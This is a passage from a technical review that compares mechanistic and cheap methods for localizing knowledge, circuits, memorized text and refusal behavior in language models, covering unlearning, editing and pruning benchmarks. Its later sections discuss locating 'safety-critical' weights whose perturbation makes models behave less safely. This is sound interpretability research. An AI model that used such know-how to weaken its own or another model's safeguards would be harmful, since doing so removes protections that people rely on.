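Adapting WAGLE and MemFlex to value vectors could also have weakened them, since WAGLE originally scores single weights and MemFlex selects LoRA modules. When the team reproduced WAGLE's own procedure on Llama, the random mask still did slightly better than WAGLE's in area (0.536 against 0.532) and clearly better in forget quality (−11.40 against −13.54). That procedure trains 80% of the weights, so the two masks must have been largely the same. At a 5% budget, WAGLE was slightly ahead in area and behind in forget quality.

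### An oracle mask on TOFU

The three scores may have lost because they failed to find the right vectors. To remove this possibility, Lee, Hwang and colleagues decided in advance where the model would learn the forget set:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set.
2. They drew a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set. These vectors are the oracle mask.
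3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the oracle mask or another random 10% that shared no vectors with it.

The two masks were the same size, and each objective used the same learning rate for both. The experiment covered NPO and three other objectives. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) also lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's hidden states in a random direction. The table gives the average area over five seeds.

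| Objective | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Across both measures, the oracle mask was ahead in 9 of 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3. This doesn't establish equivalence, but rough 95% intervals, based on the variation between seeds, allow an oracle lead of at most about 0.03 in area. Random selection beat the three scores on OLMo by 0.04 to 0.07. A second dataset, of invented personal records, gave similar results (0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random).

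These objectives supervise only the model's answers or one layer's hidden states, so they may not make good use of a correct location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore also trained Llama to reproduce, in every layer, the MLP outputs it had before it learned the forget set. Random vectors worked about as well as the oracle vectors.

For example, suppose a block has two neurons, and each value vector is a single number. A question about an author activates both neurons at 1, while a rephrased version activates neuron 1 at 1 and neuron 2 at 0. Learning the fact raised neuron 1's value by 1, so the output is 1 higher for both versions of the question.

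| Change | Output shift, original question | Output shift, rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Fact learned | +1 | +1 |
| Then lower neuron 1 by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Or instead lower neuron 2 by 1 | 0 | +1 |

Changing the wrong neuron, neuron 2, works perfectly on the original question, but the fact is still in neuron 1 and reappears when the wording changes or when later training moves neuron 2 back. An oracle mask and a random mask can therefore score the same on the questions used for unlearning and still differ in how well the forgetting lasts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not train their unlearned models further to see whether the knowledge came back.

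### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, did run such a test. In July they released two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, that had been trained to store personal data about invented people in known weights. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which were all but those in the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. During continued pretraining, text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorize enough to be useful.

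Three groups supply the forget set and three supply the retain set, so the oracle mask covers 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues used this mask in a method called OracleGrad, which trains only the weights in the mask, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. They compared OracleGrad with three existing methods. SimNPO lowers the probability of forgotten answers and trains every weight. MemFlex uses gradients to select which modules to train. AlphaEdit changes one matrix in each of five MLP blocks, based on earlier causal tracing results.

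They measured localization precision as the probability that a random weight inside the oracle mask gets a higher change score than a random weight outside it. Chance is 0.5. They tried several ways of scoring the change and reported the best for each method. The table shows results for email addresses in the smaller model. "Recalled" is the share of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

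| Method | Forget set recalled | Retain set recalled | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

OracleGrad has high precision by design because it can't change any weight outside the mask. The near-chance results for the other methods are also weaker evidence against them than they seem. A weight's gradient on one token is an input activation times the gradient at an output, and weights in the same row or column of a matrix share one of these factors. If a mask is scattered at random over the matrix, the gradients inside it should therefore look like those outside it. Gradient magnitude and Fisher scores would probably be close to chance here too, as would activation patching, because it tests whole components.

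LACUNA's masks are thus very hard to find, and a method that fails to find them might still find knowledge concentrated in a few neurons or heads. In early experiments, Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole heads and neurons, and the models memorized about as well. Models with masks of this kind would allow a better test of mechanistic methods.

To test whether the forgetting lasted, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on personal data from people outside both sets. They then prompted each model 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten profiles and counted the profiles that leaked at least once. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad, even though SimNPO's precision was near chance. So precise localization isn't necessary to resist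 this attack, at least for some kinds of data.

On the larger model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad changed it by less than 2. OracleGrad may have done less damage because it edited the right location, or because it trained only 15% of the weights.

Boglioni and colleagues report no run in the main text or appendices that would separate these explanations, such as one using OracleGrad's objective with a random mask or with every weight trainable. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, in how many weights it trains and in which ones, and its low leakage could come from any of these differences. The claim that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust therefore remains unproved. A good control would use the same objective to train a random 15% of the weights, chosen from outside both the forget-set and the retain-set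 weights. The oracle mask already avoids the retain-set weights, so a random mask that included them would be at a disadvantage even if targeting the forget-set weights made no difference.

### How the two oracle results fit together

Using the correct location brought no benefit on TOFU and seemed to bring a large one in LACUNA. These results may not conflict, because the two oracle experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

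| | TOFU experiment | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Value vectors in MLP blocks | Single weights in most of the network |
| Oracle mask | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
| How the model learned the data | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining mixed with ordinary text |
| Objective | Same for oracle and comparison | Different for oracle and comparison |
| Compared with | Random vectors | Existing unlearning methods |
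| Main evidence | Forgetting and retention in the model's answers | Leakage after further training |

The TOFU experiment, which has the better control, is good evidence that changes in many different places can stop a model from giving an answer, with no more damage to its other answers. The LACUNA experiment, which has the more demanding outcome, suggests that forgetting may last longer if the changes are in the right place, but confirming this would require a random mask. The two-neuron example is consistent with both results. Applying LACUNA's attack to the TOFU models would directly test whether location affects how long forgetting lasts, because those models already come in matched oracle and random versions.

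The unit selected for editing also matters. A value vector contains thousands of weights, and other vectors active on the same questions can easily offset changes to it. It's unclear whether changes to scattered single weights in attention and MLP matrices are as easy to offset.

### Targeting the layers that look up facts

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for mechanistic selection. It argues that causal tracing and attribution patching tend to find components that turn a stored fact into an answer, because these affect the output most directly. Editing them may leave the fact in place. The paper instead targets the earlier MLP layers that add information about the subject to the residual stream, which it calls the fact lookup mechanism.

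For a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports, they found these layers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes' accuracy at classifying athletes by sport rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they selected the MLP blocks in those layers. For more varied facts, they patched paths from MLP blocks to the components that extract the answer, and selected the blocks with the largest effects.

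The comparison included causal tracing, attribution patching, random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model. The fact lookup, patching and random selections had the same number of parameters. The table gives results for making the models forget that the basketball players play basketball. The multiple-choice column matters most because training used only the original prompt.

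| Parts trained | Original prompt (lower is better) | Multiple choice (lower is better) | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

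The fact lookup layers clearly beat both patching methods, but their lead over the whole model is much smaller. Guessing among the four choices would score 25%, so scores of 11.0% and 19.6% mean the models were avoiding the correct answer. Every player in the forget set has the same answer, so a model could score well just by avoiding the word "basketball".

The random components are a weak control in this test because the models edited there hardly forgot anything, even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues searched learning rates for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rate for the random components. A higher rate might have worked better there.

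A different task avoids the single-answer problem by having the models learn a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports. On multiple-choice questions, models trained with fact lookup chose the new sport over 40 points more often than those trained with causal tracing or whole-model training. Fact lookup also did better than random MLP blocks trained at the learning rate chosen for fact lookup. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of layers matters.

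Guo and colleagues tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and testing them on the other half. In the headline results, models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers, and those edited with fact lookup recovered about 20%. However, the appendix reports that editing random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model was competitive with fact lookup. Causal tracing was therefore a bad choice for lasting edits, which agrees with Hase and his coauthors, but fact lookup had no clear advantage over selecting parts at random. On the more varied facts, models recovered at most 7% of the answers with any method, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods.

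Guo and colleagues also used probes to check what information remained in the edited models. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. It did much worse after fact lookup edits. This supports their explanation, but the evidence is partly circular for the athletes, because the researchers had chosen the fact lookup layers by probe accuracy.

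The experiments don't include masks based on weight magnitude, gradient magnitude or Fisher scores. A gradient mask would be especially useful. If gradient magnitude favors early layers in these models, as Ding and colleagues' results suggest, a whole-network gradient mask might select many of the same MLP blocks without any analysis of how the model recalls facts.

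## Deletion and stability tests for circuits, memorized text and safety behavior

In a deletion test, a researcher removes parts of a model and measures what it can no longer do, without any further training. The result doesn't depend on a learning rate, and the model can't learn its way around a badly chosen mask. But this is also where the cheap scores are hardest to beat, because pruning researchers derived most of them to predict the effect of deletion. (Gradient magnitude and the plain Fisher score lack this advantage, since they ignore the size of the weight.)

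Activation patching measures the effect of removing or replacing one component, while a pruning score estimates the effect of removing it. Because these quantities are much the same, a mechanistic method can outperform a pruning score on a deletion test only by measuring more accurately, using a better contrast between prompts, or accounting for how components work together.

One difference between pruning and localization tests favors mechanistic methods. Pruning deletes the lowest-scoring parts, while a test of a small localized set deletes the highest-scoring ones. Taylor estimates are most reliable for deletions that barely change the loss, so a score that prunes well may still rank the few most important parts poorly. Circuit tests are closer to ordinary pruning because they delete everything outside the circuit.

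### From head importance to circuit benchmarks

In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig applied the pruning approach to attention heads. Their head importance score multiplies each head's output by a gate ξ that equals 1, and measures how strongly the loss responds to the gate:

head importance = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ|

This score follows the SNIP derivation with a head's output in place of a weight, so it estimates the effect of setting that output to zero. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used this pruning score as a baseline for their automated circuit discovery method, which removes a connection if patching it changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

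Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark on which any circuit-finding method can compete. A circuit here is a set of edges, which are connections between heads and MLP blocks. To test one, they replace the activations on every edge outside it with their values on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

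where m is the gap between the logits for the original answer and the counterfactual one, and "empty" means that every edge is patched. They repeat this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that do the task even better than the whole model.

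The table gives CMD for choosing between two names and for a simple multiple-choice task. The second column gives the AUROC for identifying the edges of a known circuit in a small transformer trained to contain it, so higher is better in that column.

| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
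| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The same, integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

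The random baseline is very easy to beat. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain every edge would have a CMD of 0.75, the same as the random result for GPT-2. This is because the largest circuit below 100% has half the edges and the score joins the measured points with straight lines, so the area under the curve is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Even a random half of the edges apparently recovers almost none of the behavior, so beating random edges shows only that a ranking contains some information. A random mask matched to the method's choice of layers would be harder to beat, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

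### Why exact effects can lose to estimates

Exact patching does much worse than attribution patching on Qwen, which is surprising because attribution patching only estimates the results of exact patching. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

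Suppose two heads each add 1 to a sum, and the model caps its output at 1. Deleting either head leaves the output at 1, so each head's exact deletion effect is zero. Each head's gradient is also zero, because the sum is 2, which is above the cap. A circuit selected by either deletion effect or gradient would omit both heads and fail completely.

Integrated gradients, the refinement in the table, averages the slope over several steps between the counterfactual activations and the original ones. If both heads rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Each head therefore scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the true joint effect. This may be why the integrated versions do so well, although they still rely on gradients.

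The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. On CPR, exact patching beats plain attribution patching on the names task for both GPT-2 (2.30 against 1.20) and Qwen (1.21 against 0.26). The version of attribution patching integrated over inputs has the best average score on both metrics.

Results also depend on the choice of contrast. If attribution patching replaces activations with their averages instead of counterfactual values, its CMD on the names task in GPT-2 rises from 0.03 to 0.29. But the test uses counterfactual values, so the version using averages was optimizing for a slightly different test. A head importance score that compares each head with zero would have the same disadvantage.

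### What the 2025 shared task added

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Mondorf's team got the best CPR scores by averaging three kinds of attribution patching with a learned mask. Their method scored 2.43 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen on the names task, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for attribution patching integrated over inputs.

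Nikankin's team had especially strong CMD scores. They resampled the training examples and removed edges whose attribution scores changed sign between samples. Removing these edges deals with the same cancellation that can make a SNIP score depend on batch size. On multiple choice with Llama 3.1 8B, however, their CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one seems to depend on the metric. Very small gaps mean little, partly because the baseline figures match the original benchmark's results on its public test set, while the entries were scored on a private one. For one model and task, plain attribution patching scores 0.11 on the public set and 0.20 on the private one. The competition also didn't compare running times.

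The baselines in the benchmark and the shared task include random edges, exact patching and several gradient methods, but not weight magnitude, activation norm or Fisher scores. (When Mueller and colleagues select edges by "magnitude", they mean the absolute value of the attribution score.) The results therefore show that gradient estimates are competitive with exact patching, but they don't measure how much either improves on a score that needs no gradients.

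Part of the difficulty is that an edge has no single weight to measure. A data-free score could multiply the sending component's output matrix by the receiving component's input matrix and take the size of the product. A Fisher-style score could square each example's attribution score before averaging. Ranking whole heads or neurons would be a poor substitute, because the benchmark counts every outgoing edge of a selected component toward the circuit's size. This counting rule probably explains much of why attribution patching of neurons did poorly.

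### Memorized text

An older comparison, *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023), did include a score that needs no gradients. It tested methods for finding the MLP neurons that let a model reproduce a particular memorized text, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which are now old and small.

They built two benchmarks. For the injection benchmark, they took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each definition, they trained a fresh copy of the model to memorize it by changing only a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors. A method's score is its recall, the share of the changed vectors that it finds.

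The deletion benchmark used text the models had memorized during ordinary training, with 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL. A good method should select neurons whose removal stops the model from reproducing one passage but not the others.

They compared five methods:

- Hard Concrete and Slimming, both adapted from pruning, learn a mask that keeps the loss on the passage low with as few neurons as possible.
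- Zero-out deletes each neuron in turn and measures the change in loss.
- Integrated gradients is the method behind earlier claims about "knowledge neurons".
- Activations is the score from the TOFU comparison (activation size times value-vector length), which needs only forward passes.

The table gives recall when the text was injected into 0.1% of the vectors and each method also selected 0.1%. The last two columns give the percentage-point drop in accuracy after deleting 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 2.8B. Accuracy is the share of a passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

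| Method | Recall, GPT2-XL | Recall, Pythia 2.8B | Recall, Pythia 6.9B | Fall on target | Fall on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Zero-out | 14.3% | 16.5% | not run | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Activations | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
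| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that pruning-based methods performed best on both benchmarks. Those methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, run a separate optimization for every passage. The comparison had no magnitude, SNIP or Fisher score, so it doesn't show how well these scores, which take less compute, would perform. The learned masks' advantage probably comes from choosing neurons jointly, as Chang and colleagues suggest. Zero-out measures the exact effect of deleting each neuron on its own and still does much worse, as exact patching did on Qwen.

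Hard Concrete's learned masks needed fewer neurons to cause about the same forgetting, but they were not clearly more specific to the target passage. In Pythia 2.8B, deleting the 0.1% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.0 points on the target and 3.7 points on other passages. Deleting the 0.5% selected by integrated gradients lowered accuracy by 30.3 points on the target and 2.1 points on other passages. In a similar comparison on Pythia 6.9B, the two methods did nearly equal damage to other passages for each point of forgetting. Related texts shared some of the neurons. In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses.

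Activations, a forward-pass baseline, ranks last overall, but it beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models when the text was in 0.1% of the vectors. With 0.5% of neurons selected in Pythia 6.9B, Activations had a recall of 59.5%, compared with 39.6% for integrated gradients. A mechanistic claim based on integrated gradients would have failed against this baseline in that test.

This may be because training a tiny set of vectors until they hold a whole sentence makes them longer. Activations includes that length, so vector length alone would be a useful baseline. If it also found the injected vectors, the benchmark would partly be measuring traces of the injection rather than where knowledge is stored.

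Chang and colleagues repeated the injection benchmark with definitions from 2022 and 2023 and with other random seeds, and reached the same conclusions. Later tests of methods for removing memorized text showed that most earlier methods, including these, traded speed against effectiveness. That work also produced BalancedSubnet, the learned mask that Merullo and colleagues compared with their curvature edit. The TOFU oracle experiment also injected data into chosen value vectors.

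### Safety regions from ten datasets

Some researchers have proposed that a small "safety region" of weights is responsible for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. Deleting the weights they identify does affect refusals, but that alone doesn't show that the region is a fixed part of the model, because a different set of harmful requests might yield different weights.

Li, Su and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (February 2026). They computed a mask from each of ten datasets of harmful requests and measured the ten-way overlap, which is the number of weights in all ten masks divided by the number in at least one. For SNIP and Wanda, each dataset had 128 requests paired with refusals, and the mask selected the top few percent of weights in every matrix. They then computed a "utility" mask from harmless instructions, removed its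 weights from all ten safety masks, and measured the overlap again. The table gives the range over the models and budgets they tried.

| Method | Unit | Ten-way overlap | After removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

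For a fifth method, which selects whole layers, they couldn't reproduce the published way of locating the region.

The paper doesn't report a chance level. Extending the two-mask calculation to ten independent random masks, each selecting a share r of the weights, gives an expected overlap of about

r¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − r)¹⁰)

| Share selected | Chance, ten masks | SNIP, Llama 2 7B | Wanda, Llama 2 7B |
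|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 9% | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The overlap is far above chance. Even if each mask selected 9% of the weights, ten random masks over a model with 7 billion weights would share less than one weight on average. Layer choice can't explain the excess, because each mask selects the same share of every matrix.

Li, Su and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not reliably identify a stable region. Their ideal is an overlap of 1, which is a very strict standard for ten finite samples. Ten-way overlap also sounds lower than it is. Suppose all ten masks share a fraction c of their weights and every other selected weight appears in only one mask. The overlap is then

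c / (10 − 9c)

If c is 80%, this gives 0.29, the SNIP result at 1%. At the other extreme, every weight outside the common core appears in nine of the ten masks, and a core of only 31% gives the same overlap. So between 31% and 80% of each SNIP mask was common to all ten datasets. For Wanda at the same budget, the range is 60% to 93%. Knowing the pairwise overlaps would narrow these ranges.

### Stability without specificity

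High overlap isn't good evidence of a safety region either. Ten magnitude masks would have an overlap of exactly 1, even though weight magnitude contains no information about safety. Wanda and SNIP both depend partly on magnitude. Wanda's masks probably overlap more than SNIP's because the input activations it uses are large in a few dimensions whatever the text, while SNIP also depends on the loss gradient.

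Removing the utility weights is a better test because it penalizes this kind of stability. A magnitude mask would have no weights left if the utility mask had the same or a larger budget. The overlap for SNIP and Wanda falls a lot, so many of the weights common to all ten masks are also important for ordinary instructions. But the remaining overlap is far above chance, which suggests that the scores reflect something the harmful datasets share. That could be the harmful content of the requests, or it could be the form of the data, since SNIP and Wanda used requests paired with refusals. Another useful control would be to compute ten masks from harmless requests that the model should decline for some unrelated reason.

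The choice of datasets also affects the result. Nine of the ten came from the same collection, and the tenth was the one used in each method's original paper. For SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, with utility weights removed, the overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added came from the common collection, but by 23.7% when it was the original paper's dataset. The near-convergence in the first case was therefore partly due to the similarity of the samples.

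Li, Su and colleagues also computed masks from datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings had more similar masks, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.77. The five categories give only ten pairs, and the correlations for SNIP on Llama 2 7B were not statistically significant. Still, the pattern is consistent with the masks partly reflecting the topic of the requests.

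The evidence on whether the masks are useful is mixed. Li, Su and colleagues cite two earlier papers reporting that freezing a safety region during fine-tuning preserved safe behavior, and another finding that it did not prevent attacks. Unstable masks could explain this disagreement, but so could differences in the fine-tuning data or in how much of the model was frozen.

### A newer safety score

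In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (April 2026) compared a new score with SNIP, Wanda, gradient magnitude and random selection. They added random noise to the selected weights instead of deleting them, then measured how much less safely the model behaved. The weights selected by their score had a larger effect than those selected by any other method, on every model and at every budget in the main comparison. SNIP and Wanda usually came next, and random weights had little effect.

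Unlike SNIP, the new score uses the gradient of a safety rating of the model's own answers instead of the gradient of an ordinary loss. It also multiplies that gradient by the typical spread of the weights instead of by the weight itself. A single weight has no spread, so the spread is presumably measured over a group of weights, such as a matrix. If so, the score ranks weights within a group by gradient magnitude alone, and the spread affects only how many weights each group contributes.

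The better result could therefore come from the objective, from how the budget was divided among matrices, or from both. The objective seems the more likely cause, since gradient magnitude on an ordinary loss usually did worse than SNIP in the same comparison.

Qi and colleagues have good evidence that SNIP and Wanda miss weights that matter for safety under noise. But noise may put SNIP at a disadvantage, because a small weight can matter a great deal under noise while its deletion has almost no effect. Their new score also uses a safety rating that SNIP doesn't, and computing SNIP from the same rating would test whether this affects the comparison. The random weights came from the whole model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the new score's lead over them comes from choosing the right layers. A deletion test with a shared objective and layer-matched random masks could give a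 different ranking.

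## Which claims require beating the cheap scores

Mechanistic masks tied with cheap scores or random masks in several of the fine-tuning and unlearning tests, and sometimes lost to them. How much a tie matters depends on the claim. Localization papers make three kinds of claim, often without separating them:

- **Usefulness:** training, editing or deleting these parts works better than doing the same elsewhere.
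- **Causal location:** the model relies on these parts to produce the behavior.
- **Explanation:** these parts produce the behavior by a particular computation.

A usefulness claim might be that layer 16 is the best place to edit the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A causal claim would be that the model relies on layer 16 when it answers "Paris". An explanation would add that layer 16 looks up the city from the tower's name and writes it to the residual stream. Each could be true while the others are false.

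### What a tie refutes

Suppose that an equivalence test supports the tie.

For a given task, budget and procedure, a tie with random masks refutes the claim that a mechanistic method selects useful parts to target. If the method ties with magnitude, gradient or Fisher scores, the parts it selects may still be good targets, but there is no practical reason to run it, because a score that takes less compute works equally well.

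How much a tie with random masks counts against a claim of causal location depends on the test. If deleting random parts does as much damage as deleting the selected ones, the behavior doesn't depend more on the selected parts than on others. A tie in a training test is only weak evidence against the claim, because a model can often learn a task in parts that it doesn't currently use for that task.

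If a mechanistic method ties with weight magnitude in a deletion test, its causal claim may still be true, since the model may rely on parts that happen to have large weights. But the tie weakens any claim that those parts are specific to the task, since magnitude ignores the task. Gradient and Fisher scores use task data, so a tie with them refutes only the claim that the mechanistic method found something these scores would miss.

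When two methods tie, it also helps to check how much their masks overlap. If the masks are nearly the same, both methods found the same parts. If they are very different, more than one answer passes the test, so it can't show that the behavior is in one place. In the entity-extraction test by Ha Xuan and colleagues, for example, patching and magnitude tied but selected mostly different heads.

Explanations are harder to test against these scores because the scores don't describe a computation, so a tie can't refute an account of what the parts do. But most explanations also specify which parts carry out each step. If deleting those parts had the same effect as deleting random ones, that would count against this portion of the explanation.

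### The case for requiring a win

One argument is that patching should produce better results than a weight scan because it can take hundreds of times as long. The argument is good for claims about usefulness but weak for the other two claims, since someone who wants to know how a model works may be happy to wait.

Another argument is parsimony. Suppose that deleting 20 heads ruins a model's arithmetic, and that deleting the 20 heads with the largest weights ruins it just as much. The simpler explanation is that the model needs many of its heads. Calling the first set "arithmetic heads" adds an assumption that isn't needed to explain either result. Evidence that deleting the first set spares other tasks, while deleting the largest heads doesn't, would justify it.

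The strongest argument is probably that plausible structure is easy to find by chance. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites earlier work in which saliency maps, probes, circuit discovery and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

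The proposed remedy is to rerun the method on randomized copies of the network and see how often a copy scores as well as the original. In one test, researchers trained linear probes on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies also did well, and probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer.

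Some trained layers pass this control. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies when the probes had to identify parts of speech. In the small language model Pythia-160M, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The input embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect prediction), and randomized layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the randomized ones. A layer that fails the control may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and survives random layers, but the probe's success is then not evidence that training put it there.

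Comparing the selected parts with a random mask tests whether they differ from other parts of the same model, while running the method on randomized weights tests whether it would find something similar in a model that had learned nothing. Patching studies could use both controls. Even in an untrained network, some heads affect the output more than others, so the heads with the largest patching effects would probably beat random heads there too.

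### Optimal edits at random heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example of evidence that looked strong but failed under a better test. The paper reexamines a method for making a language model, Alpaca-7B, more truthful by editing a few of its 1,024 attention heads.

The original method trains a probe on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generates text, the method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. This vector points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.

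Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probed heads scored clearly higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. But the probes and the vectors came from the same activations, so a head whose activations barely differ between true and false answers will have an inaccurate probe and a vector that is mostly noise. The random heads could therefore have scored lower because their edits were bad, even if their locations were fine.

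To separate these explanations, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing the probed heads then worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but editing the random heads that had failed before often did too. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the full training, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

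These results refute the usefulness claim for the probed heads on this task, at least for the text the model generates. They also undermine the inference that truthfulness is located wherever editing improves it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* had already questioned that inference for factual edits.

Wang and Veitch handled the learning rate well, using 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head. But their edits were less local than they sound, because the strength of each edit depends on the outputs of every head in the layer, even though only the selected heads are changed. A "single-head" edit can draw on information from 32 heads. An edit of fixed strength would be a stricter test. Location also seems to matter somewhat, because 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training.

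The probed heads kept a small lead on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of what it writes. A paper that reported only this metric could have concluded that the probed heads did better. This fits Ha Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that importance depends on the metric and is not a fixed property of the network.

### Where a model computes now and where it can learn

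One objection to requiring a localization claim to beat the baselines is that training tests don't measure where a model currently computes a behavior. The three-weight model illustrates this. Its output before training is 1.2 in both case A and case B. Each weight adds a term to the output, and patching replaces that term in case B with its value from case A.

| Term patched from A into B | Change in output before training | Change in output after training w3 |
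|---|---|---|
| w1x1 | 0 | 0 |
| w2x2 | 0 | 0 |
| w3x3 | 0 | 2 |

Before training, patching has no effect anywhere. Normalized recovery is undefined, because the clean and corrupted outputs are equal and the formula divides by their difference. Yet training w3 reduces the loss to zero. After that training, patching the w3 term into case B gives a recovery of exactly 1.

Patching gives the correct result here because the untrained model treats the two cases alike, so no part of it carries the difference between them. Gradient magnitude does pick w3, but as a weight to train rather than one the model uses now.

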